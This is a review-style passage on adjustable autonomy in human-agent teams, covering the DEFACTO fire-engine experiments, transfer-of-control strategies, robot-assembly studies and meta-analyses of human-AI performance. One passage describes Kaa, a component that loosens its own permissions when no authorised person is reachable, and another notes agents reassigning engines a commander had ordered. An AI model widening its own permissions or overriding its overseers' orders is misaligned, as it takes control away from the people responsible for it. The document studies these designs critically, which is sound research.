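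All three strategies that include the commander end with her. If she is on the radio and doesn't answer, no step in the plan returns the decision about the pharmacy to the team. Schurr and colleagues mention that a team-level strategy could transfer control from a human back to the agent team (written HA_T), but they did not test one. This omission is odd because when each minute of delay does more harm than the last, as in a fire, the single-agent theory generally favours a strategy that ends with the agents taking control.

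### What A_T means for the commander

The commander uses a display called the Omni-Viewer, which has two modes. Navigation Mode shows a three-dimensional model of the city, where she can drop to street level and see what a particular engine's crew would see. Allocation Mode shows a flat map of the whole area and lists the tasks that the agents have transferred to her. She can send engines only to fires on that list.

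Under A_T, her list stays empty, so she can watch every engine but cannot redirect any of them. The team has stopped both asking her about allocation and obeying her on it, though she may still be able to halt an engine.

A_T is DEFACTO's default strategy. Each engine's software holds all the strategies, and Schurr and colleagues intended the team to choose among them as the situation changed. In their experiments with people, however, they assigned a strategy to each run and compared the results. The experiments therefore tested how well the strategies worked, but not how well a team could switch between them during a fire.

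### Proxies, plans and tokens

*The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) presents the same software as a training tool. The Los Angeles Fire Department trained incident commanders by projecting an image of a fire onto a screen while firefighters, taken off duty for the exercise, played their parts over the radio. Simulated fire engines could replace those firefighters and allow much larger exercises. The simulated engines had to coordinate realistically without a central controller, so the researchers gave each team member a proxy, a program that coordinates with the other proxies on its behalf.

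The proxy software, Machinetta, has five modules. One exchanges messages with other proxies, and another communicates with the proxy's own team member, such as a fire engine. Developers have to adapt these two to each new setting. The other three are general. A state module stores the proxy's current beliefs, a coordination module reasons about the team's plans, and an adjustable autonomy module determines whether the proxy makes a decision or passes it to a person.

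The modules interact only by reading and changing the stored state, so a researcher can replace the autonomy module without changing the coordination module. The researcher can then test different rules for involving people with the same team and the same fires.

The proxies start from team-oriented plans. A plan for fighting a fire, for example, lists the roles and the constraints between them. The software stores the plan as a template and creates a copy whenever the right conditions arise, such as a new fire. A large team may be carrying out many copies at once. The proxies work out who should send which message to whom, because the plan does not specify it.

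The proxies fill the roles by passing tokens. Each token represents one role, and the proxy holding it can either accept the role or pass the token to a teammate. The first proxy to receive a token calculates a threshold, the minimum capability an engine should have to take the role. The threshold stays with the token as it moves around the team.

Suppose that capability runs from 0 to 1 and that the pharmacy's token has a threshold of 0.6. Engine 1 is far away and has a capability of 0.4 for this role, so its proxy passes the token on. Engine 2 has a capability of 0.8, but it can fight only one fire at a time and is already fighting one for which its capability is 0.9, so its proxy keeps that role and passes the token on. Engine 6 is free and has a capability of 0.7, so its proxy accepts. If engine 2's capability for its current fire had been below 0.8, its proxy would have accepted the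 pharmacy and sent out a token for the other fire.

Tokens also prevent two engines from independently taking the same role, because only the proxy that holds the token can accept the role. But each pass takes time, and a token may go to many busy engines before it reaches a free one.

The threshold belongs to the coordination module, but a designer who adjusts it to get better matches between engines and fires also changes how often the team asks the commander for help. At 0.75, engine 6 would have rejected the pharmacy too, and under A_T H the decision would have gone to her. At 0.3, engine 1 would have been acceptable, and a distant engine might have taken a fire that a nearer one could have reached sooner.

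### What carries over from one agent to a team

DEFACTO still measures a strategy by its expected utility. The single-agent model follows one decision as it passes from party to party, but in a fire many engines work on many tasks at once, and each unfinished task adds to the team's losses. Schurr and colleagues simplified the problem by treating all the engines as identical, with the same decision quality and one task each at any time. This is reasonable for simulated fire engines, but it would fit poorly for a team whose members differ, such as a crane and a camera.

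The theory also needs a different model of the person, because Friday's left out the other demands on its user's attention. Schurr and colleagues assume that the commander can keep only a limited number of agents (AG_H) usefully assigned, and that this number levels off as the team grows. Giving her 20 engines instead of 10 may add little to the number she can direct.

Software can raise the limit somewhat. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* reports a 2025 experiment in which a program suggested to the operator of a drone fleet what to do next. Operators believed they could manage 7.54 drones on average with its help, compared with 6.83 without it. Even if this 10 percent gain reflects real ability and not just confidence, it would be far too small to help a commander who has four times as many questions as she can answer.

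None of DEFACTO's four strategies includes coordination changes, such as postponing a task to gain time. These changes are harder to use in a team. When Friday delays a meeting, everyone's schedule moves by the same amount, but a proxy that delays the search for civilians may also delay a fire engine that is waiting to spray water and may be due at another fire.

Conflicting orders are a new problem for teams. Suppose the commander sends engine 6 to the hospital just as its proxy accepts the pharmacy role. Both followed the strategy, since she had the right to assign an engine to the hospital and the proxy had the right to accept the pharmacy role, but their decisions require the same engine. The team needs a further rule to determine which decision takes priority and who fills the role that engine 6 abandons.

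### A program that carries the decision

A year before DEFACTO's experiments appeared, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004), in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, described another way to involve people in a team's decisions. They wanted a few people to make the key coordination decisions for many uncrewed aircraft, without slow answers holding up the aircraft.

Teams often handle such decisions within a single coordination procedure, which makes it hard to refer one of them to a person. Scerri and colleagues represented each coordination task as a separate role. For example, choosing which aircraft should survey a valley could be a different role from surveying it. The software can then assess whether a person would make that choice better, separately from deciding who flies the survey.

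A mobile agent, a program that can move from one computer to another, carries the decision and a transfer-of-control strategy around the group. It either gets an answer from a person or makes the decision itself. In the aircraft example, it might give one operator two minutes to answer, move to a second operator for another two, and then choose an aircraft itself if neither answers.

In this design, each coordination decision can have its own strategy, whereas DEFACTO's team-level strategies treat the agent team as a single party. The mobile agent can visit several people in turn, and its strategy doesn't have to end with a person, as A_T H does. But planning each decision separately brings back the problem of the 20 engines, because several mobile agents may reach the same operator at the same time, and each will underestimate the delay unless it accounts for the others.

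### Sliding autonomy on a building site

Roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University worked on the same problem with physical robots. They preferred "sliding autonomy" because they felt "adjustable" suggested a level fixed before the work began. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), Sellner, Heger and colleagues had three robots build a square frame from four beams and four connectors, as a step towards assembling solar power arrays in orbit. A crane held a connector still, a robot with an arm inserted a beam, and a camera robot gave both the positions of the parts.

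A remote operator could take over part of the work while the rest of the team carried on. The researchers divided most tasks into an action and the monitoring of that action, and the operator could take over either one. For example, the robot arm was good at inserting a beam, but the camera was too imprecise to show reliably when the beam was fully in. The operator could judge this from the video while the arm moved the beam. When the operator moved the crane, the camera robot watched until the connector was secure, and the other robots then continued automatically.

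This kept the team coordinated as long as the operator roughly followed its plan. If she did tasks in an unexpected order or undid earlier work, the robots lost coordination. DEFACTO's commander could cause similar trouble by sending an engine away from a role that a teammate depended on.

To decide when to ask for help, the system compared how long the task would take if the robot made the next attempt with how long it would take if the operator did. The calculation for the robot is

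expected time = p × (time if it succeeds) + (1 − p) × (time lost if it fails + expected time from then on)

where p is the robot's chance of success. The estimates came from records of earlier attempts, including a separate record for each operator, and they allowed for the fact that a robot that has already failed is more likely to fail again.

Suppose a robot has a 60 percent chance of completing a task on its own. Success takes 60 seconds and failure takes 150. The operator always succeeds in 100 seconds. If the robot tries first and leaves any failure to her, the average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (150 + 100) = 136 seconds, so the robot should ask at once. But if requests from other robots will keep her busy for the next 200 seconds, asking at once takes 300 seconds. Letting the robot try first now takes 156 seconds on average, because she will be nearly free by the time it fails.

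The system could not make this correction. Sellner and colleagues acknowledged that it did not track the operator's workload, so it might request her help with several tasks at once and leave the robots waiting while she handled the tasks one by one. They proposed adding her queue to the calculation. They also found that an operator could not effectively refuse a task, because the system would usually return it to her as soon as she gave it up if its records showed that she was better at it.

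In their main experiment, the robots working alone completed a side of the square in 75 percent of attempts. Operators who controlled everything by hand succeeded in 96 percent, but this took 1.5 to 2 times as long as any mode in which the robots did some of the work. Sliding autonomy was about as fast as full autonomy, and success generally rose as the operator became more involved. But when one of the operators could help only if the robots asked, the success rate was no better than when the robots worked alone. Sellner and colleagues explain that such help is useful only if the robots can recognise when they are failing. A_T H has the same weakness, because the commander hears only about failures that the team has noticed.

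Only two operators took part, both members of the project. The researchers had wanted to use outsiders, but after 14 hours of training the novices were still three times slower than the experts. The result therefore applies to people who know the robots very well.

Dias, Kannan and colleagues (2008), in *Sliding Autonomy for Peer-To-Peer Human-Robot Teams*, later listed six capabilities that such a team needs. Three match the concerns of Sellner and colleagues: asking for help, helping the person quickly understand the situation, and keeping the team coordinated. The others are letting people intervene in small details as well as whole tasks, learning from these interventions, and setting priorities among team members. A team could use such priorities to resolve the clash over engine 6.

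### Groups and policies

A person can also reduce her workload by directing groups of robots instead of individual ones. *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007) uses the term "sequencing" for directing individuals, because the operator attends to one robot after another. In the "playbook" style, she gives a group a general instruction and the robots coordinate the details.

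Some operators changed style without being told. In one of the experiments, 23 people guided teams of three simulated robots to goals that kept appearing in new places. The researchers expected them to take each robot to its goal in turn. When the surroundings were complicated and the robots needed close steering, operators instead spread the robots out, ignored distant goals and sent the nearest robot to each new goal. They finished faster than a model of one-by-one control predicted. H in DEFACTO requires the commander to allocate engines fire by fire, so its results may understate what she could do if she could instruct the whole team.

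Goodrich and colleagues warn that, in another of the experiments, good performance by individual robots did not always lead to good team performance. Three robots had to tag opponents, and a tag required two of them to be close to the same opponent. Greater autonomy generally helped individual robots stay in contact with opponents, but a robot following an opponent alone could not tag it.

Policies are another way to change a whole team's autonomy at once. The commander's rule that no engine may leave the hospital district without her consent applies to all 20 engines. Policies can also protect coordination. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of an obligation to notify every team member when a joint goal has been achieved or has become impossible or irrelevant.

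A transfer-of-control strategy determines who tries to make a decision and in what order, while a policy determines only who is allowed to make it. The commander's rule, for example, would require an engine to get her consent but would not cover what the engine should do if her radio failed.

Bradshaw and colleagues address this with Kaa, a component meant to change the policies itself when they seem likely to lead to failure and no competent, authorised person is available. Kaa compares the expected utility of leaving the policies alone with that of other options, such as widening or narrowing a permission. If a fire breaks out just beyond the hospital district while the commander is unreachable, Kaa might let one engine leave. That could save the building, but the commander may have set the limit because she did not want software to make that choice. Bradshaw and colleagues give examples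 of the approach but report no experiment measuring whether Kaa's changes help.

### Who chooses for the team today

In most relevant designs from 2025 and 2026, either a person sets the team's autonomy or an agent decides only for itself. In *MOSAIC* (2026), a system for teams of different robots, the operator can adjust the autonomy of one robot or the full team. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that software teams record a level of autonomy for each class of work and revise it with experience. In its example, agents install routine updates on their own, but a person must approve the plan for any change to the login system.

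*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) derives a formal rule for transferring control, but only between one human and one autonomous agent. The human can take control without the agent's agreement, but control passes to the agent only if both agree. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) leaves for future work the case of several robots competing for one operator's attention.

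Methods that do consider the whole group mostly distribute tasks or attention. *Adaptive Task Allocation in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2024) presents ATA-HRL, a learning method that assigns tasks among several people and robots and reassigns them when conditions change. According to *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), ATA-HRL also sets the autonomy mode and outperforms teams with fixed autonomy. This is similar to DEFACTO's idea, but ATA-HRL learns the choice through training instead of explicitly comparing strategies such as A_T and A_T H. Fleet-DAgger directs a person's attention to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey that describes Fleet-DAgger, concludes that it is still unclear how to ensure timely human intervention across a fleet of humanoid robots.

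Wang and colleagues come closest to solving the problem of the 20 engines. In their model, a central controller decides for all the agents at once. Each agent can look for missing information itself, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can also keep looking after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early, because the person can answer while it works.

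Solving the problem exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so Wang and colleagues solve it for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. This shows how much two tasks delay each other by sharing the person. Their method combines these delays to decide which agents should ask and whom the person should answer first. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 percent of the best possible. On average, it reduced costs by 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

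The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the controller knows how likely each search is to succeed. It chooses between asking and searching for each task, not between strategies that give the team or the person control of a whole class of decisions. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) propose transfer-of-control strategies as a way for today's agents to move between acting, asking and returning control. They add that the models behind these strategies would have to account for whether an action can be reversed, what the agent is allowed to do, and whether a person is available.

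## When does involving a person make the team do worse?

In DEFACTO's main experiment, the agents sometimes saved more buildings alone than with a human commander. This surprised Schurr and colleagues. In 2003, Scerri and other researchers had concluded from tests with a similar disaster-rescue team that human involvement always helped.

### The DEFACTO experiment

The researchers connected DEFACTO to RoboCup Rescue, a simulator in which fire engines search a city for fires and put them out. Three volunteers each played the incident commander. After about two hours of training, each commanded teams of 4, 6 and 10 engines under three strategies: H (the commander decides everything), AH (each agent passes any job it cannot take immediately to the commander) and A_T H (the whole team tries to assign a job before the commander does). Each volunteer did three 15-minute runs for every combination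 of strategy and team size, or 27 runs in all. The score was the number of buildings saved, averaged over the three runs. The researchers compared it with the score under A_T, where the agents assign all the engines themselves.

With 4 engines, A_T saved about 50 buildings, and the strategies that involved a person did better. With 10 engines, A_T beat all three other strategies for volunteers 1 and 3.

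Adding engines could also lower the score when a person was involved. Volunteers 2 and 3 saved fewer buildings under AH and A_T H with 6 engines than with 4, although their scores recovered with 10. The agents working alone improved with every increase in team size, so the extra engines alone did not cause the drop.

No strategy was best throughout. With 4 engines, A_T H beat H for all three volunteers, and Schurr and colleagues take this as evidence that team-level strategies are useful in practice. But AH sometimes beat A_T H.

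### Why six engines did worse than four

The researchers did not expect the drop at 6 engines. They had assumed that as the team grew, the number of engines a person can keep usefully assigned (AG_H) would rise steadily and the quality of her decisions (EQ_H) would stay the same. Under those assumptions, a larger team should not have saved fewer buildings.

Schurr and colleagues checked AG_H first. They divided the number of orders a volunteer gave by the number of assignments per engine that the agents made under A_T. For example, if the agents make 20 assignments per engine and the volunteer gives 90 orders, she counts as directing 4.5 engines. The volunteers directed about as many engines in a team of 6 as in a team of 4. That could explain why they did no better with the larger team, but not why they did much worse. The measure is crude because a volunteer who keeps sending one engine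 back and forth will appear to be directing several.

The researchers then checked whether the volunteers had simply given fewer orders.

| Volunteer | Strategy | Orders with 4 engines | Orders with 6 engines | Orders with 10 engines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 91 | 92 | 154 |
| 1 | AH | 118 | 128 | 132 |
| 1 | A_T H | 104 | 83 | 64 |
| 2 | H | 138 | 129 | 180 |
| 2 | AH | 146 | 144 | 72 |
| 2 | A_T H | 109 | 120 | 38 |
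| 3 | H | 117 | 132 | 152 |
| 3 | AH | 133 | 136 | 97 |
| 3 | A_T H | 116 | 58 | 57 |

Schurr and colleagues describe the order totals for 4 and 6 engines as comparable. This is true of AH, and of volunteer 2 under A_T H. But volunteer 3 gave half as many orders under A_T H with 6 engines as with 4, so giving fewer orders may explain part of that volunteer's drop.

The clearest difference was that under AH and A_T H, teams of 6 sent fewer engines to each fire on average than teams of 4. Engines that fight a fire together are more likely to put it out, and they do it faster, so the researchers concluded that the volunteers' decisions had become worse.

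Suppose a large fire goes out only if three engines fight it at once. A commander with four engines can put out one fire by sending three to it, while a commander with six who sends two to each of three fires will put out none, and all three will spread. Engines per fire is still an imperfect measure of how well a commander allocates engines, because a fourth engine at the first fire would be wasted if another building were burning unattended.

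### How orders and agents' choices undo each other

The thinner spread of engines could be due to poor judgement by the volunteers, but the person and the agents could also have been undoing each other's work. The researchers reported the drop for AH and A_T H, the two strategies in which both assign engines.

Suppose engines 3 and 5 are fighting a fire at a hospital and engine 6 is fighting one at a pharmacy. The commander wants a third engine at the hospital and sends engine 6. Its proxy drops the pharmacy role and passes it to the rest of the team as a token. The token reaches engine 3, which is better suited to the pharmacy than to the hospital, so engine 3 leaves. The hospital has two engines again and the pharmacy has one, as before, but two engines have spent several minutes driving instead of spraying water. The commander sees that the hospital is still short and gives another order.

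The commander was right that the hospital needed a third engine, and engine 3's proxy followed its rule correctly. As Schurr and colleagues published it, the rule compares only how capable an engine is of filling each role. It gives a role no extra weight if a person assigned it or if teammates are relying on it.

This kind of interference would keep the number of orders high but leave fewer engines at each fire, which is what happened to volunteer 2. In another account of the experiment, the researchers reported that this volunteer's engines changed task under A_T H 54 times in the team of 4, 231 times in the team of 6, and 47 times in the team of 10. If these counts cover the same runs as the orders in the table, the engines changed task about once for every two orders in the team of 4, and nearly twice for every order in the team of 6. There would be roughly two changes per order if each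 order pulled an engine off one task and the agents then moved an engine to compensate.

The peak at 6 engines also makes sense, because interference requires both the commander and the agents to be active, and at 6 engines both may have been making many assignments. With 4 engines, the agents probably had few free engines to assign, so many decisions went to the commander. The volunteers gave about as many orders under A_T H as under H, except for volunteer 2, who gave somewhat fewer. With 10 engines, the agents could fill most roles themselves, and the volunteers gave between 38 and 64 orders under A_T H, compared with 152 to 180 under H.

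This explanation rests on one volunteer's task changes under one strategy. The counts also don't distinguish a harmful reversal from a sensible move to a more urgent fire. To test the explanation properly, the researchers could have made each order binding for a few minutes and checked whether the drop at 6 engines disappeared. They could also have given the commander one district and the agents the rest, so that neither could reassign the other's engines.

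### How much three volunteers can show

Schurr and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much the score varied between runs. Each point on their graphs averages only three runs. If scores under identical conditions had a standard deviation of 30 buildings (an invented figure), two such averages would have to differ by about 68 buildings to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. That is more than A_T's entire score with 4 engines, which was about 50.

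The results at 10 engines look more solid, because A_T beat three strategies for each of two volunteers, or six comparisons in all. But no person takes part in A_T, so the researchers probably used the same few A_T runs in all six comparisons. If those runs went unusually well, every comparison would favour the agents.

Every run also began with the same fires in the same places. By the last of 27 runs, a volunteer had seen that disaster 26 times and could have learned where to send the engines. Schurr and colleagues do not say in what order the volunteers used the strategies. If the order was fixed, practice could have raised the scores of the later strategies, or fatigue could have lowered them. However, practice cannot easily explain why people did worse than the agents, since it should have improved the volunteers' scores.

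The volunteers also worked without Navigation Mode, the system's three-dimensional view of the city. The researchers switched it off so that differences in people's navigation skill would not affect the comparison of strategies. A separate test suggests that losing this view mattered. Schurr and colleagues told 20 people that two campus buildings had just caught fire and asked them to assign engines using only the flat map. After seeing the same scene in three dimensions, 90 percent changed their assignments. In another test, people found a particular building in an average of 17.1 seconds with the three-dimensional view and 29.3 seconds with the map.

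The main experiment may therefore have understated what a well-informed commander can do. But the researchers did not check whether the changed assignments were better, and people shown a new picture and asked to decide again may feel expected to change something.

Two hours of training may also have been too little, since novices using Sellner and colleagues' assembly robots were still slow after 14 hours. Schurr and colleagues do not describe their volunteers as trained incident commanders, and an experienced commander might have kept more engines together at each fire.

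The DEFACTO experiment probably provides a few sound counterexamples, which are enough to refute the claim that people always help. It cannot show how often people do harm, or at what team size the harm begins. *The DEFACTO System for Human Omnipresence to Coordinate Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005), a short conference paper, goes further and concludes that teams must have several strategies so that they can select the right one autonomously. The results suggest that the best strategy depends on the person and the size of the team. They don't show that the agents should choose it, because a fire chief could use the same results to choose a strategy before the engines leave the station.

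### What larger studies have found

There is much more evidence on people working with AI systems, though mostly on one person using one system. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

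The researchers called it augmentation when the combination of people and AI did better than people alone, and synergy when it also did better than the AI alone. They measured each difference with Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

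Adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own when the AI was better at the task (g = −0.54). When people were better at the task, the combination of person and AI did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was 73 percent accurate on each of the two tasks below. The last column is an added calculation of how often the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were independent. That is the highest accuracy that choosing between their answers could achieve.

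| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | With a perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | about 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | about 95% |

People had something to contribute to both tasks. In the bird task, people and the AI together achieved most of the possible gain. In the review task, they scored four points lower than they would have if people had accepted every answer the AI gave.

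When a task has only two possible answers, overruling the AI improves accuracy only if the person is right more than half the time when she does it. A review, for example, is either genuine or fake, so overruling the AI either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. If people overruled it on 20 of every 100 reviews and accuracy fell from 73 to 69 percent, they must have corrected 8 wrong answers and spoiled 12 right ones. A person's accuracy over all the cases doesn't determine whether she helps by overruling the AI, because that depends on which cases she chooses to overrule.

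Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so poor judgement about when to overrule the AI would directly lower the score. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, but it loosely fits the DEFACTO results. People helped small teams, where they were better than the agents at assigning engines, and hurt two of the three large teams, where the agents were better.

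The type of task also mattered. Combining people and AI reduced performance in tasks that required a choice among fixed options (g = −0.27). Assigning a fire engine is a task of this kind. Combining them seemed to improve performance in tasks that required people to create something, such as a text or an image, although a gain that size (g = 0.19) could be due to chance.

### Newer systems, similar losses

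These losses seemed to be fading, which was one reason to doubt that they would persist. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people can supervise AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss among its studies from 2022 and 2023.

The losses reappeared in the successor to that analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, and almost none of its studies had been in the earlier analysis. It included 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments, with 171 results, also measured the AI alone. In these, the combination did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone (g = −0.35, 95 percent confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Excluding eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers reduced the loss to g = −0.20.

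These averages do not directly measure the harm a person does. A combination that performs worse than people alone but better than the AI alone counts as a loss, even though adding the person improved the result. Someone deciding whether to leave people out of an agent team needs to compare the combination with the AI alone, so the most relevant figure is the −0.54 from 2024, for tasks at which the AI was better.

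Most experiments can't show when involving a person makes the team do worse. The 2026 analysis drew on 451 experiments that compared human-AI combinations with people alone. It could also compare the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, in only 54 experiments. The others can show that an AI assistant helps its user, but not whether the user helps the AI.

The newer analysis also offers some evidence for dividing the work. The combinations did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled separate parts of the task. In 2024, only three experiments had tried a fixed division, too few to show a clear benefit. Dividing the work might reduce the interference in DEFACTO, since a commander and a group of agents that control different engines cannot undo each other's assignments.

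However, Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such patterns may have other causes. For example, experiments that divided the work may also have used easier tasks or more skilled people. The researchers also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, so some findings are probably due to chance. The pattern for AI explanations has already changed. They made no significant difference in 2024 but were associated with larger gains over people alone in 2026.

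The 2026 analysis also has an unusual weakness, which is that AI agents did nearly all of the work, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers. The checks on that work were reassuring but small. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent, built on another company's model, repeated the exercise. The second agent agreed with 90 percent of the decisions about which abstracts were relevant and 83 percent of those about which papers to include, and it found no incorrect figures.

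The analysis also included only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear well after the experiments they describe, so many of the AI systems it covers are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026. If the 2024 pattern holds, then as AI gets stronger, involving a person should become more likely to make the team do worse in tasks where that person has the final say and no information of their own.

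A person will not necessarily catch an AI's errors just because a situation is new to the AI, although that expectation is a common reason for keeping a commander in charge of a disaster response. *Confirmation bias* describes a 2021 experiment by Liu and other researchers on three difficult tasks. People and AI together did no better than the AI alone, even on examples unlike those the AI had trained on. But a commander may know things that no test example contains, such as that a building stores chemicals, and an experiment in which the person and the AI see the same material cannot measure the value of that knowledge.

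### When people clearly help

People have also improved on an AI that was better than they were. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 11,008 answers from 667 people to multiple-choice questions drawn from a set of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

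People working alone were right 55.5 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4o and 39 percent for Llama. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, to roughly 80 percent, which is higher than the model's accuracy alone. Working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16 points, even though Llama was less accurate than the average person. The estimated effect of working with a model was not clearly negative for any of the 667 people.

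People always worked alone before they worked with the AI, so practice could have produced some of the gain. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with another 3,056 answers that let them estimate learning and fatigue separately, and the main results held.

Working with the AI more than doubled a person's odds of answering correctly even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so the gains did not come only from copying it. Someone with a 30 percent chance alone would have about a 49 percent chance with the AI. An AI that has the wrong answer can still help a person find the right one, for example by reminding her of a formula or exposing a gap in her reasoning.

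The researchers then applied the same method to an older experiment, with 1,621 people and 65,840 answers, in which the AI gave a recommendation and an explanation but people could not reply to it. People with the AI's advice did better on average than people or the AI alone. But on every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. Overall, people with the advice achieved only 21 to 38 percent of the gain they would have made by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

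This is a serious problem for anyone who includes a person as a safety check, because the check matters most when the AI is wrong, and those were the cases in which its advice did harm. Averaging these cases with easier ones can hide the problem, since a person who accepts almost everything will score well as long as the AI is usually right. People in this experiment varied nearly as much in how readily they deferred to the AI as in their own judgement. A commander who does well with a reliable team could therefore do badly with a less reliable one, even if her skill has not changed.

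Conversation may explain why people helped in one dataset and failed to catch errors in the other, but the datasets also differed in their questions, people and AI systems. An experiment that gave the same people the same questions, with and without the chance to reply, would be a better test of this explanation.

Skill at the task also doesn't fully predict who will work well with an AI. Riedl and Weidmann separately estimated each person's ability to answer alone and with an AI, and found a correlation of at most 0.64. People who were better at working out what the AI knew gained more from it, although they were no better at solving problems alone. If the same is true of agent teams, a fire department that chose its commander only by how well she fights fires could pick the wrong person. It would do better to test candidates with the agents they will command.

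These findings don't transfer directly to a fire. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and an AI that scored 97 percent alone would leave a person at most three percentage points to add. The experiment also paired each person with only one AI. A commander who talked to each of ten agents for one minute would need ten minutes, and the fires would spread in the meantime.

### From one AI to a whole team

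A person can also harm a team of several agents in ways that would not appear in an experiment with one AI. They may leave agents idle because they have too many to direct, or break up a group that was working well. Human operators did help Sellner and colleagues' team of assembly robots, but they were experts working with only three robots.

Researchers can explore more team sizes in simulation. *Should we get involved?* (2025) does this with a software framework for studying the roles a human operator might play in a team of robots. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times without tiring a human operator, but if they also simulate the operator, the results depend on what they assume about her. The DEFACTO researchers assumed that the operator's decisions would be equally good for any team size, and they discovered the drop at 6 engines only by putting real people in charge.

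## How can a team predict which strategy will work best?

In DEFACTO's experiments, the best strategy depended on who was in command and how many engines she had. A fire department can't test every commander with every size of team, so it needs a way to predict the results from a few short trials. *Towards Flexible Coordination of Human-Agent Teams* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) criticises earlier work for lacking formal tools to analyse such strategies, and offers tools that help predict how each one will perform. A companion paper from the same year gives equations for the strategies A_T, H and A_T H. The equations depend mainly on the quality of the commander's decisions (EQ_H) and the number of agents she can keep usefully assigned (AG_H).

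### DEFACTO's equations

A team makes many decisions at once, so Schurr and colleagues divide time into equal steps and add up the results for all the engines. Each engine completes one task in each step. The team gains the quality of every decision, EQ, and loses one point for each task that remains unfinished. If AG is the number of engines and F is the number of fires at the start, the value of A_T over T steps is

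EU(A_T) = Σ [AG × EQ − (F − AG × t)], summed from t = 1 to T

Suppose four engines face 20 fires and each of the agents' decisions is worth 5 points. In the first step, the team gains 4 × 5 = 20 points and loses one point for each of the 16 fires still burning, for a net gain of 4. The next four steps add 8, 12, 16 and 20 points as the number of fires falls. After five steps, all the fires are out and the team has 60 points.

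Under H, the commander's decisions have a quality of EQ_H, which the researchers assume is higher than the agents'. But she directs only AG_H engines, and because people decide more slowly than software, she does not start until step t_H. Until then, every fire loses the team a point in each step:

EU(H) = Σ [AG_H × EQ_H − (F − AG_H × (t − t_H))] − F × (t_H − 1), summed from t = t_H to T (the last term is subtracted once)

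Suppose the commander can direct three of the four engines and starts in the second step. By the end of the fifth step she has made 12 assignments, while the agents alone would have made 20. H is then worth 12 × EQ_H − 82 points. It matches the agents' 60 points only if each of her decisions is worth about 11.8 points, almost 2.4 times as much as one of theirs.

In the equation for A_T H, the agents work alone until the commander is ready, and then she takes over:

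EU(A_T H) = Σ [AG × EQ − (F − AG × t)], summed from t = 1 to t_H − 1, plus Σ [AG_H × EQ_H − (F − AG − AG_H × (t − t_H))], summed from t = t_H to T

With the same numbers, A_T H is worth 12 × EQ_H − 42 points. The commander's decisions now need to be worth only 8.5 points each, or 1.7 times as much as the agents', for the team to do as well as it would without her.

A_T H beats H by 40 points in this example, however good the commander is. If the agents' decisions have any value, the equations always give A_T H a higher score than H, because the agents do useful work while she is getting ready. This agrees with the experiment for teams of four, in which A_T H beat H for all three volunteers. However, the equations can therefore never show when the agents should leave the decisions to her from the start. They also don't cover AH.

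The published equations need correcting in two places. First, when the commander takes over under A_T H, the equation subtracts only one step's worth of finished fires. That is right if she starts in step 2, but if she starts in step 4, the agents will have put out 12 fires and the equation subtracts only 4. Second, the equations keep adding points after the last fire is out. Ten engines would put out 20 fires in two steps, yet the equation for A_T adds another 60 points in the third. This overstates how well large teams perform, unless the user stops the calculation when the last fire is out.

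Schurr and colleagues used the equations to graph results for four imaginary commanders in teams of 2 to 10. The commanders had high or low decision quality and a high or low limit on the number of engines they could direct. The value of H and A_T H rises more steeply in small teams when the commander makes better decisions, and keeps rising in larger teams when the commander can direct more engines. For a commander with both advantages, whom the researchers considered the most realistic case, these curves eventually flatten and A_T overtakes them.

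### A short trial of the commander

Schurr and colleagues suggest estimating EQ_H by running H with a small team, such as four engines, and comparing its score with A_T's. The better the commander does, the larger the team in which it makes sense to involve her.

Ignoring delay, H is worth AG_H × EQ_H and A_T is worth AG × EQ, so H wins as long as

AG < AG_H × (EQ_H / EQ)

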